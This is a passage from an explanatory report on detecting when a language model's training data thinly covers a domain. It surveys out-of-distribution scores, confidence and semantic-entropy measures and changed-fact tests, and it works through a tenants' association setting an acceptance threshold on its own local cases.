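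The questions also cover only documented work, since every answer appears on a trusted public website. A sheet metal worker's sense of how far a panel will spring back after bending isn't in the test unless some official document describes it. A low score could mean that the fact appears in very few places, that developers' filters removed the page, or that the model saw the fact and didn't retain it, but it can't mean that nobody wrote the information down.

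Model rankings on *ORQA* and *GDPval* are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the models tested on both. As with other benchmarks, this similarity helps only in choosing between models.

*ORQA* could support a direct test of coverage, because its developers extracted a source passage for each question. Researchers could count how many documents in an open corpus state each fact, then compare healthcare and office questions with similar counts. If most of the gap disappeared, it was probably because healthcare facts appear in more documents. If it remained, the first thing to check would be the questions.

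## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Document counts and benchmark scores describe whole domains, but someone with a single question needs a warning about that question. Out-of-distribution detection tries to provide one by flagging inputs that are unlike a reference set of familiar ones. The methods in this section examine only the question, so they can run before the model starts answering. Each produces a score, and the user chooses a threshold beyond which a question goes to a person instead of the model. The methods differ in the access they need and in which coverage gaps they miss.

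### How probable the question is

A language model gives every token in a question a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. To set a threshold, one computes the perplexity of many familiar questions and picks a value that few of them exceed. Computing perplexity requires the probabilities of the question's own tokens, which any open model provides but many commercial services don't return.

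Perplexity is good at detecting an unfamiliar style and much worse at detecting unfamiliar content. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on one collection of texts, then used perplexity to distinguish that collection from others. The AUROC was 0.987 when the familiar texts were short movie reviews and the unfamiliar ones were business reviews. It was only 0.602 when both sets came from the same news site, with five topics as the familiar texts and 36 other topics as the unfamiliar ones.

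Perplexity can miss an unfamiliar input partly because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose a 40-token question about a town's levy on second homes has a perplexity of 20. Replacing the town with an obscure one lowers the probability of a single token from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000. The perplexity rises only to about 24, and two ordinary questions could easily differ by more than that. Arora and colleagues also found that repetition makes text much more probable, so a long, repetitive input can look familiar whatever it is about.

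A probable sentence can also be false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on statements about where cities are, and measured the probability of the object in each statement. For Gemma 2 9B, the averages were similar for true (0.181), false (0.187) and fictional (0.172) statements, but only 0.019 for statements with made-up names. The Llama models gave fictional statements somewhat lower probabilities than true ones, but the drop for made-up names was far larger.

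Like the membership inference tests described earlier, low perplexity can't show that a model trained on a particular document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a 12-billion-parameter model, average token probability separated Wikipedia training text from similar unseen text with an AUROC of just 0.516. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used a test that takes much more compute because it trains many comparison models, and the AUROC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

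### Distance from familiar texts

Another method uses the model's internal numbers. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted it from classifiers to models that generate text. Ren and colleagues averaged the lists of numbers that the model computes for a text's tokens, which turns each text into one point in a space with many dimensions. They did this for a set of familiar texts and calculated the mean of the points, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the points vary in each direction and how the directions are related. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text z from the mean is:

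distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose each text is represented by two uncorrelated numbers, and familiar texts have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both four units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(16/4) = 2 and √(16/1) = 4. The second point is more unusual because familiar texts vary less in that direction. Ren and colleagues leave out the square root, which gives 4 and 16 but ranks the texts in the same order.

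One test used a model that had learned to summarise BBC news, with 10,000 BBC articles as the reference set. Distance to this set distinguished BBC articles from casual dialogues almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was only 0.651. The difference between publishers mattered because the model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

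Ren and colleagues improved the result by also measuring each text's distance from a broad collection of web pages and subtracting it from the score. The score then measures how much closer a text is to BBC news than to the web in general. This raised the AUROC for CNN and the Daily Mail to 0.828.

In a second test, with an English–French translation model, none of the methods detected legal text as unfamiliar. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.51, so several did worse than guessing. The legal texts shared 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, more than any other test set. The model translated them well, so it was reasonable not to flag them. Familiar words may be most of what a model needs for translation, but a model that has seen every word in a hardship case may still not know how courts decide such cases.

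The formula also assumes that familiar texts form one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that the texts in generation tasks often form several. Suppose a reference set contains letters about rent, clustered around −3 on some scale, and letters about tax, clustered around +3. The mean is 0, so a text at 0 has a distance of zero even though no familiar text is near it.

### Averages that hide unusual words

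Averaging over tokens can make different texts look the same. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with imaginary two-token texts. The tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance can't distinguish them.

AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which some tokens count for more. It learns a set of directions w. For each direction, the weight of a token z is proportional to exp(β × w·z), where w·z measures how far the token lies along that direction and β controls how uneven the weights are. The squared distance is then:

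d² = Σ over directions (weighted average of w·z in the new text − weighted average of w·z in the reference texts)²

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, and the first gets about 98% of the weight, so their weighted average is about 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0, so their weighted average is 0 and d² is about 3.7. If β is 0, all the tokens count equally, and with enough directions the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

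Training leaves the language model unchanged. It makes the distances of familiar texts small, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. It requires only familiar texts, but adding unfamiliar ones improves the results.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment with the two methods, giving both the same number of parameters. In the table, "missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

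| Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, AP-OOD | Missed, Mahalanobis | Missed, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit stories | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

AP-OOD missed 4.7% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best earlier method. Nearly all the improvement came from news articles, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts were most alike.

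The improvement was much smaller in translation, where AP-OOD missed 75.3% of unfamiliar texts and the Mahalanobis distance missed 80.5% when both used the model's representation of the input. Legal text remained hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.63. AP-OOD is therefore an advance for summarising news, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Hofmann and colleagues also caution that good results on a few test sets may not carry over to the many untested kinds of unfamiliar text.

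### Familiar to the model or to the reference set

Newer language models give good results even with the simple distance. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used Qwen3 models without further training. On requests to a digital assistant, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter one. With movie reviews as the familiar texts and other collections as the unfamiliar ones, the largest model reached 0.951. A more elaborate detector did no better with that model, and it did much worse with the smallest one on the movie reviews.

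But the reference set consisted of requests or reviews from the test itself, not Qwen3's pretraining corpus. Qwen3 had probably been trained on a lot of text like the supposedly unfamiliar examples. The AUROC of 0.951 is therefore evidence that the method can distinguish movie reviews from other text, which is useful for keeping a company's chatbot on topic, but not that it can distinguish between what Qwen3 has and hasn't learned.

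Even an open pretraining corpus is awkward to use as the reference set. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on such broad web data has blurred the line between familiar and unfamiliar text. A sample of the corpus may also contain almost nothing from a narrow field. If one document in 2,000 concerned German tenancy law, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. Removing those five would hardly change the mean and covariance, so the distance of a tenancy question would be a poor indicator of how many tenancy documents the model had seen.

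Most tests also compare clearly different kinds of text, such as news and chat. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. The difference is subtler when someone asks about the law of a small jurisdiction, because the question may closely resemble thousands of questions about larger ones. Comparing BBC articles with CNN articles is a better guide to that situation than comparing BBC articles with dialogues, but even BBC and CNN articles differ in house style.

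*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a model's internal representations may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, because training never required it. The researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to try to separate those images from images of dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs.

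Even when the numbers do contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, irrelevant numbers can obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind to expect.

This evidence comes mostly from image classifiers that learned a fixed set of labels. Training encourages a language model to represent finer distinctions, since almost any of them can help predict the next word. The results with Qwen3 suggest that larger models represent more of them. But representing the difference between two towns is easier than representing how much the model has learned about each.

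### Features that respond to known names

Some models have internal signals that track whether they can recall facts about a person or place. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for such signals with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method requires an open model and an autoencoder already trained for that model.

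The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature that was active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85. They scored each feature on all four types and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for every type.

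The resulting features responded to small changes in spelling, with one active for "Michael Jordan" and another for "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often.

The features also influence how a model responds. When the researchers artificially increased the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the known-entity feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the features help determine whether these models answer, and are not just a by-product of rare spelling.

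However, this definition of "known" is too loose for a thinly covered domain. A model that can name a town's country and population knows two facts about it, but may never have seen its bylaws. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded entities for which the model got only one fact right, so their study doesn't show how the features behave when knowledge is patchy. A hardship case also has no name for the model to recognise. They caution that this form of self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts.

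A signal of whether the model is familiar with a type of fact would come closer to what is needed. Merullo and colleagues found that the linear formula described earlier works reliably in OLMo-7B once the subjects and objects of a relation have occurred together in training about 1,000 times on average. One could therefore test whether the formula works as well for "the second-home levy of" as for "the capital of". But the test needs several examples with known answers, and someone who had those might check the model's answers against them instead.

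### Searching for the nearest training text

If a model's training corpus is public, one can skip the internal signals and search for text like the question. The indexes described earlier make exact searches fast. A simple measure is the share of a text's word sequences that appear anywhere in the corpus:

overlap = sequences of n words found in the corpus ÷ all sequences of n words in the text

Duan and colleagues measured how many of the seven-word sequences in documents held out of training also appear in the Pile, an open training corpus. The average overlap was 62.3% for FreeLaw, a collection of American court opinions, 41.0% for medical research articles and 32.5% for Wikipedia. A 200-word document has 194 such sequences, so FreeLaw's average corresponds to about 121 of them.

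A legal document that a model has never seen can therefore look mostly familiar. Courts repeat standard phrases, quote the same statutes and cite the same cases, so the shared sequences may come from everything except the part that decides the outcome. One threshold also won't suit every field, because by these figures an overlap of 45% would be high for an encyclopedia article but low for a court opinion.

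Searching by meaning would find the paraphrases that an exact search misses. It works by turning every passage in the corpus into a list of numbers and looking for the closest ones, which takes a lot of computation for trillions of tokens. It also brings back the problem of what "close" means. For the question about a levy on second homes, the closest passages may describe other towns' levies.

Search has the advantage of returning documents a person can read. A reader can see when all the hits concern other places, but can't tell what is missing from a perplexity of 24 or a distance of 4 alone.

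### When familiarity misleads

A model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so detecting them doesn't show that its judgment will be worse. Arora and colleagues also trained classifiers on the familiar texts and tested them on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on movie reviews labeled 93.8% of them correctly and 94.4% of the business reviews, although perplexity had almost always flagged the business reviews as unfamiliar. Another classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. When its test sentences came from a different source, perplexity flagged them about as reliably (AUROC 0.946), but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

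Familiarity also doesn't help much in deciding which answers to trust within a domain. Ren and colleagues compared their distance score with human ratings of summaries. Across all the collections, texts closer to BBC news tended to get better summaries, with a Kendall's tau of 0.336. Among the BBC articles alone, there was almost no correlation (0.015). The score could be used to detect texts from outside the model's domain, but not to identify which of its ordinary summaries were bad.

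For judgment tasks, the most serious failure occurs when a question looks familiar but the training data contains no decisions from the relevant court or other decision-maker. In an invented example, an 84-year-old tenant asks how the court in her town usually rules when a tenant has dementia and the landlord wants the flat for a relative. The court has heard twelve such cases and published none of them. The training data contains the statute, hundreds of advice pages and some rulings from other courts.

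| Method | What it would probably find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Common words in a common order | Passes |
| Distance | A point close to other tenancy questions | Passes |
| Known-entity feature | A town about which the model knows other facts | Passes |
| Nearest-text search | The statute, advice pages and rulings from elsewhere | Passes, unless someone reads the hits |

None of the methods flags the question as unfamiliar, because everything in it is familiar and only the answer is missing. The model might answer from other courts' published rulings, which could be quite different from what this court does. A careful reader of the search results could notice that none of the rulings came from her town.

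Researchers could measure how common this failure is by comparing courts that have many published rulings with courts that have none, in towns that appear about equally often in an open corpus. They would ask a model trained on that corpus the same question about each court, changing only the name, and calculate how well each detector separated the two groups. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the detector did little better than chance at distinguishing courts with published rulings from courts without them. Matching the towns is essential because large cities probably publish more rulings, so a detector could otherwise score well just by detecting famous names.

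## Detecting unreliable answers

A question can look familiar even when the training data doesn't contain its answer, so it makes sense to examine the answer as well. Researchers can check the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, and its internal activations as it answers. These all measure the model's uncertainty, so they can miss errors in a thinly covered domain, where a model can be very sure that another country's rule applies.

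### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This method can be used with any model. Michael and colleagues used it in their May 2026 study and found that the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Their questions about age at death show this most clearly, because the task stays the same while the margin of error changes. When a guess had to be within one year of the true age, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. (Some models had probably memorised the life tables used for scoring, but the pattern remained in answers that showed no sign of this.)

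Difficulty also depends on the model. On 86 logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, GPT-4o was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was underconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%. If thin coverage makes a domain hard for a model, the model's confidence will probably fall by less than its accuracy.

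*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this expectation. Averaged over 11 models, the expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.15 on a set of science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works. The AUROC was almost the same on both (0.64 and 0.66), so stated confidence was about equally good at ranking answers in the two sets, but the percentages were far less accurate on PopQA. The two sets differ in more than coverage, so other differences could also explain the gap.

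### Confidence in five languages

Models also express confidence in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all now old models, on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts encouraged phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest share of the five languages.

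The table compares these shares with the error rates for all answers, which follow from the reported accuracies.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, all answers that were wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
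| Llama 3.1 8B, all answers that were wrong | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

In each of these languages, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong seven or eight percentage points less often than its answers overall. Its wording was about equally useful as a sign of accuracy in all four, and it was wrong more often outside English mainly because it had learned fewer of the answers. The small Llama model's strong wording was almost useless as a sign of accuracy in every language.

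How confidently a model words its answers also depends on the habits of each language. GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, while it hedged most of its Japanese answers. A user who switches languages can't assume that "certainly" means the same thing in both. All five languages studied have plenty of text online, so the study doesn't show what happens in a language like Wolof, which has far less.

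### Token probabilities

A model also gives each token a probability as it writes an answer. One common score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the inverse of the answer's perplexity. If a four-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is the fourth root of their product, or 0.52. If the doubtful token is the number in "six months", this average makes the answer look safer than it is. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use the lowest probability instead, which is 0.1 here.

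Step-by-step reasoning makes the probability of the answer token a less useful measure of confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, however poor the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

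Token probabilities also depend on wording. When stating a notice period, a model may divide its probability between "six months" and "half a year", so the probability of each phrase is lower than the model's overall confidence in the answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by comparing meanings instead of words. It has four steps:

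1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can check.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares.

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers a question about a notice period ten times. Seven answers mean six months, two mean three months and one means nine months. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all of them are wrong. Some versions weight each meaning by token probability instead of counting answers.

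In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a simpler score based on the same groups. They sample 20 answers and take the largest group's share as the confidence, which would be 0.70 in the example above. They also tested whether a correction learned on one set of questions works on another. The correction, called Platt scaling, adjusts the log odds of the confidence:

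ln(c′ ÷ (1 − c′)) = w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) + b

Here c is the original confidence and c′ the corrected one. Researchers fit w and b to answers they have already marked right or wrong. Another model then rewrote each answer with a suitable hedge, such as "probably". Even when w and b were fitted on a different set of questions, calibration error fell by 30% to 62% with the group-share score and by 12% to 47% with the confidence expressed in the answer's wording.

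This is encouraging for domains with few marked answers, but Yeh and colleagues point out that the two sets must be miscalibrated in the same direction. In the study by Michael and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was underconfident on science questions, with average confidence of 87% and accuracy of 97%, so a correction learned there would raise its confidence. On the logic puzzles, it was already overconfident, with average confidence of 64% and accuracy of 35%. If w is 1 and each average stands in for a single answer, the correction that raises 87% to 97% also raises 64% to about 90%. A correction from an easy, well-covered domain could therefore worsen overconfidence in a thinly covered one.

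### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose a small, fictional German-speaking country requires landlords to give nine months' notice to tenants over 65 and three months' notice to all others, however long they have rented the home. The model's training data contains a handful of pages about this rule and many thousands about Germany's, which bases the notice period on the length of the tenancy.

Suppose a user asks how much notice an 84-year-old tenant must get after six years in her flat, in a country where the right answer is nine months but the German rule would give six. If the model has a 98% chance of answering "six months" in each sample, the chance that ten samples all give that answer is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. When they do, semantic entropy is zero. The token probabilities are high, and the stated confidence probably is too, because the question resembles thousands of others to which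 six months is the right answer.

Sampling more often wouldn't help. It would make the 98% a more precise estimate of how often the model gives this answer, but it wouldn't show whether the answer is correct under the law. Asking other models may not help either, because they have probably learned from much the same text. In the test of Taiwanese law, 11 of the 13 models gave the same wrong answer to the question about the two sons' inheritance.

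### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A model's internal numbers, or activations, may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answers. Researchers look for these signs by marking a set of answers right or wrong, recording the activations for each one, and training a small classifier to predict the marks from the activations.

Gros and Devanbu did this for computer programs, where hidden tests can check whether an answer works. When a program failed, they had stronger models look for the smallest change that would make it pass, and they labeled the lines that had to change as wrong. GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so they fed its programs to a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters and used that model's activations.

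The table shows how well four methods identified incorrect lines in GPT-4o's programs. The last column covers tasks from real GitHub projects. For that column, the classifier was trained only on the other collections, which are mostly short, artificial exercises.

| Method | AUROC, all collections | AUROC, GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with five other samples | 0.72 | 0.75 |
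| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The classifier was the best of the four methods when its training data included similar programs, but agreement among samples was clearly better on programs unlike those in the training data. This is a problem for thinly covered domains, where the marked answers needed to train a classifier are hard to get. Part of the classifier's score of 0.76 may also come from recognising which collection a program belonged to, because GPT-4o solved 85% of the tasks in one collection and 24% of those from GitHub.

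Gros and Devanbu then applied a classifier trained only on code to 1,200 natural-language answers, some of which contained invented claims. It reached an AUROC of 0.72, which is surprisingly good for such a large change of subject. But its probabilities were overconfident. Even after the researchers rescaled them using marked answers from the new set, the Brier score was only 7% better than always forecasting the base rate, so the probabilities weren't much use. The classifier might still help someone decide which answers to check first.

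### Distance from another answer

Researchers can also apply out-of-distribution detection to answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each step of writing as a classification in which the model chooses one token from its whole vocabulary. Unlike the distance measures for questions, this method doesn't need a reference set of familiar texts.

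Just before choosing a token, the model has computed a list of numbers, z. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, w, and in the simplest case the model picks the token with the highest w·z. One of the study's two scores measures how far z would have to move before a different token won:

distance = |(w₁ − w₂)·z| ÷ ‖w₁ − w₂‖

w₁ holds the weights of the winning token and w₂ those of an alternative. Suppose "six" has weights (1, 0) and "three" has weights (0, 1). If z is (3, 1), "six" wins and the distance is 2 ÷ √2, or 1.41. If z is (2.1, 1.9), "six" still wins, but the distance is only 0.14, so a small change to z would have produced "three". The full method adjusts for the size of z, then averages over many alternatives and every token of the answer, and a low average suggests an error.

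The study tested small open models on reasoning questions. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Common sense | Arithmetic problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Distance from other tokens | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

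The distance score did best on all three tasks and added almost nothing to the running time. But the comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because with three samples it can take only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10). Asking the model about its own answer worked reasonably well for Qwen, but no better than guessing for a smaller Llama model. Liu and colleagues caution that their methods may lose their advantage when answers are only a few tokens long.

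This score would probably also miss the borrowed notice period, because a model that has learned the German rule thoroughly will be far from choosing any number other than six.

### Scores that ignore the answer

A confidence score can do well in tests without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated questions ranging evenly from impossible to trivial, with ten answers to each. A score that depended only on how easy the question was proved almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence.

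Real methods can also fail to distinguish well between different answers to the same question. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the model's confidence in its most common answer with its confidence in its least common one. The difference in stated confidence was only 0.03 larger than the difference between answers with the same meaning on the science questions, and 0.07 larger on PopQA. A classifier that used only activations from the question showed no difference, as expected, because its input is the same for every answer. Asking the model whether a particular answer was true distinguished the answers better, with differences of 0.18 on the science questions and 0.25 on PopQA.

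A score that measures only a question's difficulty can still help identify questions that a person should answer. It can't help choose between two answers to the same question, or warn a user who gets a wrong answer to a question the model answers correctly nine times in ten. Xia and colleagues tested only short factual questions in English and left out methods based on repeated answers.

### When experts disagree

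Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known right answer. Suppose instead that ten judges would split six to four on whether the eighty-four-year-old tenant may stay. If a model answers ten times and also splits six to four, its semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, not far below the 0.80 in the earlier example. A detector might flag the model as unreliable even though it has reproduced the judges' split. If the model sides with the landlord all ten times, its entropy is zero and the detector doesn't flag it. The second pattern may be more common, since Linzmayer and colleagues found that the models they tested on disputed medical cases generally gave more concentrated answers than the physicians.

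Varied answers can mean that the case is hard, that the model lacks knowledge or, as Gros and Devanbu note, that the prompt is vague. One way to tell these causes apart is to add information to the prompt. If the answers to a legal question converge once the prompt names the court and the date, the question was probably too vague. If they converge once the model has the statute and some local rulings, it probably lacked knowledge. If they still vary, the case may be hard, or the model may be bad at using the documents.

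A model's stated confidence can be ambiguous. For example, "60% confident that the tenant should stay" could be a forecast of the court's decision or an estimate of the share of judges who would agree. The prompt should specify which is meant, because the forecast could be checked against a court record, while the estimate would need a panel of judges.

Token probabilities and distances between tokens are harder to use. Most of the tokens in a 400-word ruling reflect choices of phrasing, so an average over all of them carries little information about the decision. The word that states the outcome usually comes after the reasoning, when its probability is already close to 1.

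A classifier needs labeled answers to train on, and for disputed cases the label would normally be the majority view of a panel of experts. The classifier would then learn to predict whether most experts would agree with an answer, which may be useful but isn't the same as predicting whether the answer is well reasoned.

### Changing one decisive fact

Repeated sampling asks the same question again and again, so it can't show which facts the answer depends on. A changed-fact test alters one fact at a time and checks whether the answer changes when it should. Here is the borrowed notice period again, with a model that always applies the German rule:

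| Tenant's age | Years in the flat | Right answer | Model's answer, ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6 | Nine months | Six months |
| 40 | 6 | Three months | Six months |
| 84 | 4 | Nine months | Three months |

Semantic entropy is zero in every row. But the answer changes with the length of the tenancy and not with age, which is the reverse of how the law works in this country. Someone who knows that age matters there could spot the problem without knowing any of the notice periods. Someone who didn't know this would still learn that the model is relying on the length of the tenancy, and could look up whether the notice period legally depends on it.

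In a hardship case, the test needs several samples of each version because a model's verdict can vary between samples. Suppose two models each decide for the tenant nine times out of ten. The researcher then changes the case so that the tenant has no dementia and has family next door. One model now decides for her only twice in ten, while the other still does so nine times. Both models had a semantic entropy of 0.33 on the original case, so sampling that case alone could not have distinguished them. The second model seems to be reacting to the type of case, perhaps to any elderly tenant facing eviction, without weighing the facts that make this one a hardship. Because the researcher changed two facts at once, a further test would change each separately.

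A third version should change an irrelevant detail, such as the street name. If that also changes the verdict, the model's reaction to the dementia is weaker evidence that it recognized the dementia as relevant.

Changed-fact tests also work when experts disagree about a case. Judges who are split over the verdict may still agree that a second medical report would strengthen the tenant's position. Physicians who disagree about how soon a patient needs care may likewise agree that new chest pain makes it more urgent. The researcher can then score whether the model's answer moves in the agreed direction, without deciding who was right about the original case.

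A model can pass the test and still give a wrong answer. It may react to the dementia but give it far too much weight, or apply a rule that uses the right facts but the wrong numbers. Someone also has to choose which facts to change, and in a thinly covered domain the decisive fact may be one that only a local practitioner would think of.

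## Deciding when to rely on a model in a thinly covered domain

A detector produces a score, but someone still has to decide how good that score must be before anyone acts on the model's answer. Published benchmarks rarely help in a domain with little text, because most of them test something else. The user has to test the model on local cases, in this order:

1. Define the decision and what each kind of mistake would cost.
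2. Collect local cases and have experts judge them.
3. Run the model and a detector on every case.
4. Use some of the cases to set a threshold for accepting the model's answers.
5. Test that threshold on the remaining cases.
6. Repeat the test when the model or the cases change.

Suppose a tenants' association in the small, fictional country from the previous section advises members on whether to file a hardship objection, and would like a model to handle some of the cases.

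### The cost of a mistake

The association pays a lawyer €60 to review a case. If a wrong answer costs a tenant €1,200 on average, letting the model answer alone is worthwhile only if its error rate is below 60 ÷ 1,200, or 5%. (Lawyers make mistakes too, which would raise the limit a little.)

That average combines two mistakes with very different consequences. A tenant who is wrongly advised to object loses some court fees, but one who is wrongly advised not to object may lose her home. The association could set a stricter limit for the second mistake, or let the model answer alone only when it recommends objecting.

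### Local cases and local experts

The test cases should come from the association's own files, in the proportions in which they normally arrive. Published rulings would be a poor substitute because courts tend to publish the noteworthy ones. The cases should also be more recent than the last change in the law and be kept offline so that no developer can train on them.

Several lawyers should judge each case independently, before they see the model's answer. They also need to agree in advance on how to count errors when their judgments differ. One option is to count an answer as wrong if most of the lawyers reject it, and to report the split cases separately.

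The association then runs the model as it plans to use it, with the same version, instructions and documents. To detect unreliable answers, it asks the model about each case ten times and records how many answers agree.

### Setting the threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases that pass a reliability threshold, and a person handles the rest. The two results that matter are the share of cases the model answers and its error rate on those cases. Researchers often call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to training-data coverage.

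Here are the association's results for its first 100 cases:

| Answers that must agree | Cases accepted | Errors among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100 | 18 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 78 | 7 |
| At least 9 of 10 | 64 | 3 |
| All 10 | 50 | 0 |

It decides to accept only unanimous answers. But it can't use these 50 error-free cases as evidence that the threshold works, because it chose the threshold for having no errors on them. With enough thresholds to choose from, one will probably look good by luck.

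### Why the test needs 59 accepted cases

The association now applies the threshold to new cases. If the true error rate among accepted cases were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So after 59 accepted cases without an error, the association can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A model with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

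Since the threshold accepts about half of the cases, the association needs about 118 new cases to get 59 accepted ones. Allowing for errors or choosing a stricter limit takes more:

| Errors found | To claim below 10% | To claim below 5% | To claim below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

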